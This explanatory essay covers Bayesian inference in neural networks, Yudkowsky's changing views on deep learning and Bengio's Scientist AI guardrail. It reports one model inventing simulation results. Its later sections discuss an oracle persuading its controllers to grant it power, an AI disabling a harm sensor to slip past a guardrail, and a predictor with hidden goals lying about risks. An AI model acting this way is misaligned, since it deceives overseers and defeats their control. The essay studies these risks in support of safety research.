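The match depends on the features being independent within each category, as the simpler version of Pathfinder also assumed. Suppose instead that everything blue had fur and nothing else did. Fur would then add no information and the right answer would be 90%, but weights calculated for independent features would give odds of 81 to 1, or 99%. Gradient descent on labelled examples would learn smaller weights that correct this, because it fits the category directly and doesn't need a model of how the features arise.

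In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a sea-blue colour and a round shape each suggest vanadium on their own but together always mean palladium. No weights would solve this, because two positive weights can only add up to a stronger case for vanadium. The network needs extra units, as it does for XOR.

Yudkowsky predicted that whenever a messy-looking neural network works, it "will turn out to have Bayesian structure", and that Bayesians would then explain what its weights mean. They can explain the weights of a single logistic unit, but mostly can't explain the billions of weights in a language model.

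### A score for predictions

Probability theory entered large networks mainly through their training. The usual training objective for language models and image classifiers is cross-entropy, which penalizes the network by −log p for each example, where p is the probability it gave to the right answer. The penalty is 1 bit if that probability was 50% and 6.6 bits if it was 1%. Yudkowsky derived the same logarithmic score in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*.

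Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, set out what this score rewards. Suppose each training sequence comes from one of many possible tasks, and the network has to answer a question after seeing some examples. The lowest possible average loss belongs to the Bayesian prediction:

P(answer | question, examples) = sum over tasks of P(answer | question, task) × P(task | examples)

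For example, suppose half of the training sequences record tosses of a fair coin and half record tosses of a two-headed coin. After three heads, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin is two-headed, so the probability of another head is 8/9 + 1/9 × 1/2, or 94%. In the training data, a fourth head also follows three heads 94% of the time. A network that learns this frequency therefore makes the Bayesian prediction without being given a prior or a formula.

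The theorem describes a perfect learner with unlimited data. It holds for every network architecture, including those that can't perform the calculation, and it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the best weights. The prior is just the mixture of tasks in the training data, which may be a poor guide to later cases.

### Image generators

Latent variables survived most visibly in networks that generate images. In 2013 Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the variational autoencoder, which joins two networks. An encoder takes an image x and outputs q(z | x), an approximate posterior over some latent variables z, usually as a mean and a spread for each one. A decoder takes values drawn from that distribution and tries to reproduce the image. Training raises a lower bound on the log probability of the image:

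log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term, an average over values of z drawn from q, rewards accurate reconstruction. The second measures how far q is from the prior p(z), which penalizes the encoder for every detail it records about a particular image. To produce a new image, a programmer draws z from the prior and runs the decoder on it.

Blei and colleagues had used the same kind of bound for their topic model, but their program had to search for a new q for each document, whereas the encoder learns to produce one in a single pass. Griffiths and colleagues explain that this spreads the computation needed for inference over many cases but adds a source of error, because the encoder may miss the best approximation in the chosen family of distributions.

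Diffusion models use a much longer chain of latent variables. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed them in 2015, and Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel made them competitive in 2020. Their procedure adds a little random noise to a photograph a thousand times, until only noise remains. Each noisy version depends only on the one before it, like the speech sounds in a hidden Markov model. A network learns to reverse the steps and can then turn fresh noise into a new picture.

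This arrangement avoids the problem that had made deep belief networks so hard to train. The designers choose the noising process, so a program can produce the latent variables of a training image by adding noise, and nobody has to infer them. The variational bound then reduces to the simple task of predicting the noise in a noisy image. Ho and colleagues found that the pictures improved when they dropped the weights that the bound assigns to different noise levels. Like Google's translation team, they started from a probability calculation and then departed slightly from it because the results were better.

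### Networks trained to output posteriors

A more direct use of the theorem is to choose the prior deliberately. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced prior-data fitted networks, which work as follows:

1. Write a program that generates artificial datasets, with a new random rule behind each one.
2. Show a transformer some rows of a dataset with their answers, and train it to predict the answers for the other rows.
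3. Repeat this for a very large number of datasets.
4. Give the trained network a real dataset. It predicts the missing answers in one pass, with no change to its weights.

The program in the first step has the same role as a generative model in Church, since it can be any process that a computer can sample from. But *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) explains that sampling and variational methods start again for every new dataset, whereas these networks do the main computation for inference once, during training. In cases simple enough to compute the exact Bayesian estimator, *Universal priors* (2026) found that a trained transformer approximated it remarkably closely.

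The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables such as medical or business records. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reported that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. In November 2025 the company Prior Labs released a version for up to 50,000 rows. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reported that on a standard benchmark, this version beat every other model that works in a single pass. *TabPFN-3* (2026) followed in May and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) in September.

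Comparisons by other researchers are less favorable. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes scores for TabPFN-3 and XGBoost, an established method that combines many decision trees. On a diabetes dataset, TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 and XGBoost 0.828, a difference well within the reported spread. On MIMIC, a large collection of intensive-care records, TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 and XGBoost 0.819, a difference larger than the spread. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* also found no overall advantage for the foundation models. This is roughly what a Bayesian would expect, because a good prior helps most when data are scarce.

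### Inference that nobody built in

Language models also improve at a task when their input contains examples. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Australia: Canberra, Peru:", a model is likely to continue with "Lima". The first two pairs fit both "capitals" and "largest cities", while the third fits only "capitals". In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that this in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference about a latent variable, the kind of text the examples come from. They trained a transformer on artificial text from a mixture of hidden Markov models. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) reports that the transformer learned to infer the source from examples. This result showed that in-context learning could work that way, but not that it does in a model trained on ordinary text.

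Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained transformers to predict the next symbol produced by processes with hidden states. With three hidden states, an ideal observer's beliefs about the current state are three probabilities that add up to 1, so each set of beliefs is a point in a triangle. As the observer updates on different sequences of symbols, the points trace out a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. The team found the same fractal in the network's internal activity with a linear projection, although they hadn't trained the network to report beliefs about hidden states. This shows that the network's activity contains the information in an orderly form, but a projection alone can't establish how the network uses it.

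Agarwal and colleagues compared the full set of probabilities a network predicts with the exact answers. In one test, each sequence reveals a new pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time. After 12 pairs, the eight unused outputs are equally likely, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. A transformer with 2.7 million weights matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average. It can't have memorised the possible pairings, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

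In a second test, the network had to track a hidden Markov model with five states, whose probabilities it received at the start of each sequence. Its average error was below 0.0001 bits on sequences of the length used in training, and about 0.03 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. A plain layered network of the same size, which received the whole sequence as one long input, was off by about 0.4 bits, as was the LSTM, an older recurrent design that had done well on the pairings. Mamba, a newer design without attention, did well on both tests. Agarwal and colleagues noted that they had found Bayesian inference about the task, not about the network's own weights.

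The follow-up found a limit to this ability. The secret function on 16 symbols was equally likely to be a rotation, which adds a fixed number and wraps round after 15, or an arbitrary pairing. The first pair always fits some rotation. If the pairing is arbitrary, the second pair has a 1 in 15 chance of fitting the same rotation, and if it does, the third has a 1 in 14 chance. After three matching pairs, the odds of a rotation are therefore 210 to 1.

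A small transformer learned this with an average error of 0.12 bits when the symbols were ordinary numbers. When Dalal and colleagues scrambled the labels in every sequence and supplied the key at the start, the error rose to 1.28 bits, and a network 112 times as large still had an error of 1.17 bits. The network could learn to read the key perfectly as a separate task, but it could not learn to combine the key with the arithmetic. With rules of the form y = ax + b, it failed even on ordinary numbers.

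Scrambling did no harm when the rule swapped symbols in pairs and could be recognised without arithmetic. Labels would make no difference to an ideal Bayesian in any of these tests. The networks closely approximated Bayes' theorem where the necessary calculation suited them, but the theorem about cross-entropy did not indicate where they would fail.

### Predictions that depend on order

Suppose a language model sees 50 tosses of a biased coin and gives the next toss a 30% chance of heads. It then makes up 100 further tosses from its own predictions. If it treats all the tosses as interchangeable, its predictions after the invented tosses should still average 30%, because it has learned nothing new. This is the martingale property:

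P(next item | data) = P(any later item | data)

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 for Bayesian behaviour. With coin tosses, most models passed on short runs, but their predictions often drifted on long ones. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short runs. Some models' uncertainty also shrank too slowly as the data grew. Falck and colleagues gave the example of a drug company using a model to fill in the missing results of a half-finished trial. The forecast could depend on which patient the model filled in first, although the order is irrelevant.

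They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but the test does not establish that. A language model's step-by-step predictions always multiply into one probability distribution over whole sequences, and a Bayesian who expected the coin to drift back towards fairness would fail the same test. The failures do show that the models did not treat the tosses as interchangeable, which is a serious fault in a drug trial. Small lapses also build up over a long run, like slightly unreliable premises in a long chain of logic.

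Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, replied that order effects worsen a model's logarithmic score by a measurable amount, but that a model with these effects may still predict nearly as well as an exact Bayesian. They traced the effects to the part of a transformer that encodes each word's position. This is a fair answer about average performance, but it doesn't help someone who needs one trustworthy forecast from one ordering of the data.

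### Cold posteriors

Ordinary training finds a single setting of a network's weights. A Bayesian neural network keeps a posterior over all possible settings and averages their predictions, which is what the theory recommends. In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues found that this made image and text classifiers worse than ordinary training did. The predictions improved only when they sharpened the posterior by raising it to a power:

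P(weights | data)^(1/T)

Bayes' theorem requires a "temperature" of 1, but the best results came from much lower temperatures, which produce "cold posteriors". At a temperature of 0.1, posterior odds of 3 to 1 between two settings become 59,049 to 1, the same effect as counting all the evidence ten times.

Laurence Aitchison suggested that the labels do carry extra evidence. People who build image datasets often keep only pictures on which several annotators agree, so one label stands for several judgements. In 2021 Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used hundreds of specialised chips to sample the posterior far more accurately. They found that the effect largely disappeared without the shifted and mirrored copies of images that engineers add to training data. But the more accurate posterior did surprisingly badly on images unlike those in the training set, such as blurred ones.

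A Bayesian can blame all of this on a wrong prior or a wrong model of the labels, and may well be right. But nobody knows how to write down a realistic prior over millions of weights, and companies that build language models still train a single set of weights.

### Testing language models on updating

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The logarithmic score rewards calibration, and training on text can produce it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that before GPT-4 was trained to be an assistant, its confidence on multiple-choice exam questions differed from its accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on average. After that training, the gap was about 7 points. Training for answers that people prefer does not reward calibration in the same way.

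*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models revised their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models could get an exact answer. Its tasks used invented proteins with invented properties, so models could not rely on remembered biology. A model received a prior over eight classes, chose experiments, and updated its probabilities after each result.

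Models that had to answer immediately gave the correct class, by the end, at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian program did. When the same newer models could write out their reasoning first, their answers on the simpler problems were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program throughout.

A harder version of the problem required a simulation. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but couldn't run it, and reported invented results. Given a programming tool, it wrote a correct Monte Carlo program, and its answer matched the Bayesian result. These successes show that language models can apply Bayes' theorem when they work through a problem, but they are weak evidence that the networks follow it when they answer directly.

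Language models have more trouble updating their beliefs in a Bayesian way over long conversations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing games updated in a roughly Bayesian way at first and then less and less so. In the early rounds, their internal beliefs were more Bayesian than the ones they stated.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, checked whether models agree with themselves. In one item, a model reads reports about whether a textile plant will close, some from a newspaper of unknown reliability. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless. The overall probability must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation and measured the gap between a model's direct answer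 and the one its other answers implied. The gaps below are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%:

| Model | Average gap | Reasoning per answer (tokens, or word pieces) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

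Models that reasoned more were not more consistent, and neither was a single model when it happened to reason longer about the same question. Most of GLM's inconsistency came from answers that changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Gemini's and Haiku's inconsistencies persisted however Potash phrased the question and differed from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them.

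The gaps were close to zero when an artificial problem stated every number and largest when a model had to interpret words like "usually" and combine several claims. Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be less accurate, so the gap is a useful warning sign when the correct answer is unknown. But a small gap does not guarantee an accurate answer. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the correct probability by 0.34 on average, about four times its gap, partly because "usually" does not specify a number.

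## How did Yudkowsky and his readers revise their view of neural networks?

Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 that any neural network that worked would turn out to have Bayesian structure. He took much longer to accept that such networks might lead to general intelligence. He changed his mind in stages between 2016 and 2023, and people still argue about how wrong he was.

### From cliché to AlphaGo

In October 2007, a year before his essays on AI design, Yudkowsky wrote a post about people who urge others to "think outside the box" and then point to where the outside is. His example from AI was neural networks. He wrote that everyone outside the field offered them as the revolutionary new idea, although the idea was three decades old and there was "still no general intelligence". He was mainly mocking the claim to novelty, but his remark about the lack of general intelligence only has force if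 the reader takes it as a bad sign for neural networks. In 2008 he was more careful and declined to draw any conclusion from that record.

DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, beat a professional Go player in a match announced in January 2016. Yudkowsky wrote that this was a sign that advanced AI might be close, though he had not seen Deep Blue's chess victory or robotic cars that way. He took the result to mean that human intelligence might be fairly simple and that existing algorithms had captured some of its foundations, but he did not conclude that deep learning would lead all the way to advanced AI.

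In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Yudkowsky suggested during the match that expert commentators were mistaking lost positions for even ones, because AlphaGo played to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Someone later recalled hearing from a MIRI employee that the match had surprised him.

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published in October 2017, Yudkowsky admitted that he would not have predicted the original AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". AlphaGo Zero was a simpler and stronger successor that learned without any human games. Its single network suggested moves, a search improved on the suggestions, and the network then learned to predict the improved choices. After three days of playing against itself, it was better than any person.

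He nevertheless counted the result as a point for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, but AlphaGo Zero improved without using centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that one capable system built around one simple tool is little evidence about systems with much broader abilities. Yudkowsky was right that his mistake had been to hold a position too close to Hanson's, but that concerns only speed and simplicity. As for method, the program that surprised him had learned to judge Go positions by gradient descent, and nobody could tell from its weights how it judged them.

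### Language models

Yudkowsky still had doubts about scaling in 2021, after GPT-3. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said recent progress was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who had made something like a prediction of it. But he did not believe that anyone could simply extend the GPT design to 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had, and get human-level performance. Ngo asked whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it became general. Yudkowsky could not think of any in particular, and said his picture of the future did not require him to know such things.

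GPT-4 changed Yudkowsky's view further. In Lex Fridman's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a podcast interview of 30 March, he said that he had been wrong to doubt how far neural networks would go, and that Gwern Branwen had been closer to the truth. He had expected progress to need more separate discoveries on the scale of the transformer, ending in one that clearly made the difference. Instead, he said, GPT-4 was "kind of on the threshold". He told another interviewer that spring that it had gone a bit further than he had thought the approach would go.

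In a TED talk the same year, Yudkowsky described modern AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices" of numbers that engineers nudge towards better performance until they start working. He guessed that AI smarter than humanity was zero to two breakthroughs the size of the transformer away. His description of the technology had hardly changed since 2008, when he called a neural network a system travelling "up a performance gradient". But he was then criticizing the fashion for neural networks, and by 2023 he expected the technology to work and was warning people about it.

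### What had he predicted?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, collected passages from the old posts to show that Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to succeed. They support this to different degrees:

- In a comment from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote "I'm no fan of neurons". This is the most direct statement of his attitude, but he was replying to the commenter who called himself Marvin Minsky, in an argument about the book *Perceptrons*.
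- He imagined someone building a large, brain-like network and waiting for intelligence to emerge, then wrote: "And nothing happens. Why should it?" He was attacking an argument from resemblance, which can be bad even if its conclusion is true.
- He wrote that a network trained by backpropagation resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. This says nothing about whether the network will work.

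Turner bases his case on the passages taken together. He asked whether someone who expected the deep learning revolution could plausibly have written them, and that seems unlikely.

One defender replied that Yudkowsky was making fun of people with shallow reasons, and pointed out that the same essay described, with obvious enthusiasm, a robot controlled by a neural network. Turner's side answered that the robot supports the opposite reading, because its builders understood every neuron. It was the kind of design Yudkowsky wanted, and it had little in common with a language model.

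The defender also suggested that if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of modern networks, he would probably have kept quiet for fear of speeding up something unsafe. Turner objected that someone with a dangerous but correct forecast can publish a cryptographic hash of it, which hides the forecast but can later prove what they wrote. Turner added that someone who wants to avoid drawing attention to an idea can simply not mention it, whereas Yudkowsky mocked it repeatedly.

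Turner added that if a sealed prediction would have raised people's opinion of Yudkowsky's foresight, the lack of one should lower it. This follows from Bayes' theorem, though the effect may be small. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Yudkowsky foresaw deep learning, and a 20% chance that he would have left such a record if he had. Finding no record lowers the probability that he foresaw it from 50% to about 44%. The defender accepted this for an ideal reasoner but thought that in practice people should lose credit for wrong predictions, not for missing ones.

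By the end, Turner and the defender disagreed about much less. The defender had argued only that the networks people were promoting in 2007 did not show that the revolution was coming, because it also needed better designs and much faster computers. He or she had never claimed that Yudkowsky foresaw it. Turner agreed, and the defender then accepted that the record was evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement of which research would work, though not necessarily against his judgement of which research would be safe.

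Others defended Yudkowsky by comparing him with his contemporaries. One reader who had followed neural networks in 2008 recalled how unimpressive they were, with leading researchers boasting of winning contests on handwritten digits. According to this reader, Yudkowsky always allowed that networks could work, objected to them mainly as unsafe, and was wrong about the timing, as was nearly everyone but Shane Legg. This fairly describes the field's mood, but Yudkowsky went further than many of his contemporaries, who doubted neural networks without ridiculing the people who had hopes for them.

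A stronger version of the charge against Yudkowsky became popular in 2025. A critic claimed that around 2016 Yudkowsky still expected symbolic AI to reach general intelligence before deep learning. This contradicts his 2008 essays, in which he had already rejected symbolic AI. In January 2026 the critic checked the original Facebook comments and withdrew the claim, attributing it to faulty memory.

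### The brain as a general learner

Some members of LessWrong had made the case for neural networks to Yudkowsky's readers well before GPT-3. In 2015 Jacob Cannell posted *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* on the site. Yudkowsky's 2002 paper had described the mind as many specialised parts shaped by evolution, but Cannell argued that the brain is mostly one general learning system whose regions become specialised largely through what they learn. If so, building an AI requires a good learning algorithm, a suitable network and enough computing power, and deep learning was already supplying all three.

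Cannell cited as evidence an experiment in which researchers rerouted the nerves from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, much like those in the visual part of the brain. The size of the genome also supports his view. It holds about 6 billion bits, while a human brain has something like 10¹⁴ connections, so genes cannot set each connection separately. They could still specify much of the brain's structure through general rules, so neither fact shows that a brain starts out blank.

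Another reader with similar views said they changed their mind between 2010 and 2014, when they realised that gradient descent, with a few simple tricks, approximates Bayesian inference reasonably well. This was a reason to favour neural networks for someone who already accepted Yudkowsky's view that all successful learning is Bayesian underneath. Researchers had feared that training would get stuck at poor settings of the weights, but this problem turned out to matter much less in very large networks.

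Cannell's allies also credit Hans Moravec, a roboticist who forecast from the growth of computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted human equivalence in 2028. Yudkowsky later cited Moravec as having wrongly predicted human-level AI for 2010. Yudkowsky's critics replied that 2010 was only Moravec's date for a supercomputer as powerful as a brain. Training requires running a network an enormous number of times, so a machine that can barely run a brain-sized network cannot train one. Readers still disagree about which date Moravec meant, but forecasting AI from when computers would match the brain's power has worked better than Yudkowsky expected when he dismissed it in 2008.

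Cannell's side goes too far in describing deep learning as reverse engineering of the brain, since the transformer owes little to neuroscience. Yudkowsky told Scientific American in 2016 that he didn't expect the first strong AIs to use algorithms discovered through neuroscience, just as the first aeroplanes didn't look like birds. That forecast has held up much better than his doubts about neural networks.

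Another critic on LessWrong attributed the mistake to taste, saying that Yudkowsky had learned from Jaynes to prefer Bayesian networks because they were principled and elegant, and that he counted the inelegance of neural networks against them. The commenter thought AI researchers should use "whatever works". Someone replied that this was a bizarre position for anyone who cares about safety, since it amounts to calling for an AI that nobody can prove harmless. They were answering different questions, because an elegant theory may make it easier to prove things about a system without affecting whether that system will be the first to work. Yudkowsky wanted both advantages from the same mathematics, and his arguments that it would help with safety were much better than his arguments that it would work first.

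### Grown, not crafted

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They describe modern AI as "grown" rather than crafted, because training sets the weights and engineers don't know what most of those weights do.

Yudkowsky and Soares still think that people can understand intelligence. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the book's online supplement, they concede that attempts to understand it "met with years of dead ends and stagnation", while the approach of growing AIs succeeded. But they think intelligence has general principles. The same human brains that evolved to chip handaxes went on to design nuclear reactors, which would be strange if every task needed its own kind of thinking.

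They also think researchers have already found some of these principles. One of their examples is the Solomonoff prior, which makes precise the idea that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief. It halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that expresses it. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable, so it takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,024 in its favor to make the two equally probable. Yudkowsky and Soares list simplicity among the questions that are "actually solved and well-understood". That is true of the definition, but nobody can calculate the weights exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every hypothesis.

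Their example of a machine that people understand is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They write in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that its engineers could have explained the exact meaning of every number in it. Deep Blue shows that people can understand a machine they built even when it outperforms them at a task. But it could only play chess, and today's strongest chess programs use neural networks to judge positions.

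Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Deep Blue with a demonstration by the independent research lab Transluce, whose researchers asked a small language model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger. It chose 9.11. Some of the most active units inside the model were associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those units, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded hard because he had never seen anyone find and remove a mistaken thought inside a language model. He also noted that the same bug would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. He and Soares guess that such research is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be.

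### Has the argument changed?

Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine Asterisk, objected that Yudkowsky and Soares had reached the same conclusions as before about a completely different technology. The systems Yudkowsky imagined in 2008 were hand-coded, she wrote, yet "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". She thought deep learning might weaken the story, because today's most capable AIs pick up human values and ways of thinking from the human writing they learn from. The philosopher William MacAskill also complained that the book took too little account of recent progress.

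Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning had never been central for Yudkowsky. He said Yudkowsky had made guesses about which methods would work, some of them wrong, but that his main claim was that any sufficiently capable AI would be very hard to aim at human flourishing. Someone who plays the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. Sabien added that alignment would be hard even for a machine whose every part people understood, and that deep learning makes it harder. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in the supplement that their core arguments don't depend on whether people can understand intelligence.

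The reply answers the charge of inconsistency, because Yudkowsky had already called neural networks opaque and unsuitable for Friendly AI in his chapter on AI risk. But facts about one kind of AI can't do much to support an argument that applies to every kind. Another critic answered Sabien that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "almost certain to kill everyone", and that getting from the first to the second requires details about how real systems work. The comparison with Stockfish has the same gap, because Stockfish is designed to win, while the dispute is about what a trained AI will want.

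Yudkowsky's old example of an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces illustrates what such details might look like. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, pointed out that neural networks have since learned to produce realistic human faces, without the gross errors one might expect if complicated concepts were so easy to get slightly wrong. She suggested that human values might be learnable in the same way. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he always expected a powerful AI to know what people mean by happiness, and doubted only that it would care. The faces are evidence that an AI could learn what its instructions mean, but they don't show whether it would be motivated to follow them.

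## Is anyone still trying to build safe AI on explicit probability?

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, hopes to build a powerful AI with no goals of its own, so that the question of what it would want doesn't arise. He calls it Scientist AI. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true, and people or other programs would decide what to do with the estimates. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit institute in Montreal, to build it.

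Other researchers want mathematical guarantees about what an AI will do, or study when a person and a machine share a concept. They all use explicit probabilities, but hardly any propose doing without neural networks.

### A predictor without goals

Language models learn to continue human text, and companies then reward them for answers that people like. Bengio thinks imitating the text can teach them human drives and the rewards teach them to please. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but software would rewrite a claim X as "author A wrote X" and treat "X is true" as a latent variable that may help explain why A wrote it.

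Suppose half of a firm's new drugs work, and the firm praises 95% of those that work and 80% of those that don't. Its praise then raises the probability that a drug works from 50% to only 54%. A model that imitated the firm would repeat the praise.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest design. Its target is an explicit probability, the posterior probability of each statement given a prior and a fixed set of data. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so a neural network called the Predictor estimates it. A second trained model can propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, for the Predictor to rate and average over. Ordinary code then decides whether to release the answer.

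LawZero plans to use the Predictor first as a guardrail. When another AI proposes an action, the Predictor would estimate the probability of harm, and the code would block the action if the estimate was too high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which introduced Scientist AI, also suggests using Scientist AI to help build even smarter AIs, and describes this job as particularly dangerous to give to AI agents.

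Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warned that a skilled oracle might persuade its controllers to give it more power. Bengio proposes to avoid this by never rewarding the Predictor during training for the effects of its answers.

A critic of the 2025 design objected that a system that ignores the effects of its own forecasts will predict the real world less accurately. The 2026 version handles this with Pearl's do-operator. Suppose publishing a probability q of a bank run changes the true probability to 10% + q/2. Only a forecast of 20% would still be right after publication. If panic feeds on itself more strongly, a low forecast and a high one may each be right once published. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between them to the surrounding code, which must follow criteria that people can inspect.

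### A bound on harm

A guardrail also needs a rule for acting on uncertain estimates. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of possible theories about the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' forecasts may give too little weight to the right one. Relying on the most pessimistic theory would be safe but might rule out every action. The paper's solution is to rely on the most pessimistic theory that is still credible.

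To apply this, rank the theories by posterior probability. A theory is credible if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. For example:

| Theory | Posterior | Share | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 26% | 2% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 40% |

The average forecast is 2.6%. The guardrail uses a 2% chance of harm if α is 10%, which excludes theory C, and a 40% chance if α is 1%, which includes it.

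The right α depends on how much confidence the designers want. If one of the theories really generated the data, then 1 divided by its posterior behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is at best fair, and does not grow on average. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. The true theory's posterior therefore has at least a 95% chance of never falling below a twentieth of its prior. More generally, if α < δ × P(true theory), where P is the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment:

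true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the credible theories

If A, B and C started out equally likely, 95% confidence requires an α below 1.7%, so the guardrail has to assume 40%.

The proof requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero, and the smaller that prior is, the more cautious the guardrail has to be. A theory of the whole world would have an enormous number of competing theories. If its prior were 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, the guardrail would have to take into account theories with a share as small as about 4 in 10³², and one of them would probably rule out almost any action.

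Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 0 prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. With intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. With large values, it usually underestimated the danger of arms that had an even chance of causing an explosion. The bound is mathematically sound, but this experiment gives little reason to prefer it to averaging.

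The bound also assumes a definition of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when people come to harm, and another predicts when a sensor records harm. While the sensor works, both fit the data equally well, like the tanks and the clouds in Yudkowsky's story. An AI could then avoid what the second theory counts as harm by disabling the sensor. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough α, the guardrail would keep both theories and could block the first attempt at tampering, but only if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

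### Could the Predictor itself be dangerous?

A neural Predictor might develop hidden goals and lie about risks. The 2026 paper argues that this is very unlikely. It groups all possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the correct posterior, and proves that at every step of training:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any of these groups before training. C limits how much training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false reassurances. Suppose a chatbot could badly harm 100 people only if the Predictor misjudged 100 messages to each of them, and 1% of Predictors would misjudge any given message. If the errors were independent, the probability of a Predictor making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

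They offer this number only as an illustration. A network's errors are rarely independent, and a single wrong idea about what upsets people could cause all 10,000 errors. Rarity before training is also weak reassurance, because almost no untrained network can recognise a dog, yet training reliably finds one that can. The argument therefore depends heavily on C being small. Bengio and colleagues expect this because nothing in training rewards harmful effects, but they acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R. They also accept that the network might contain beliefs that it can't express in words, so the neural part brings back some of the opacity that explicit probabilities were supposed to remove.

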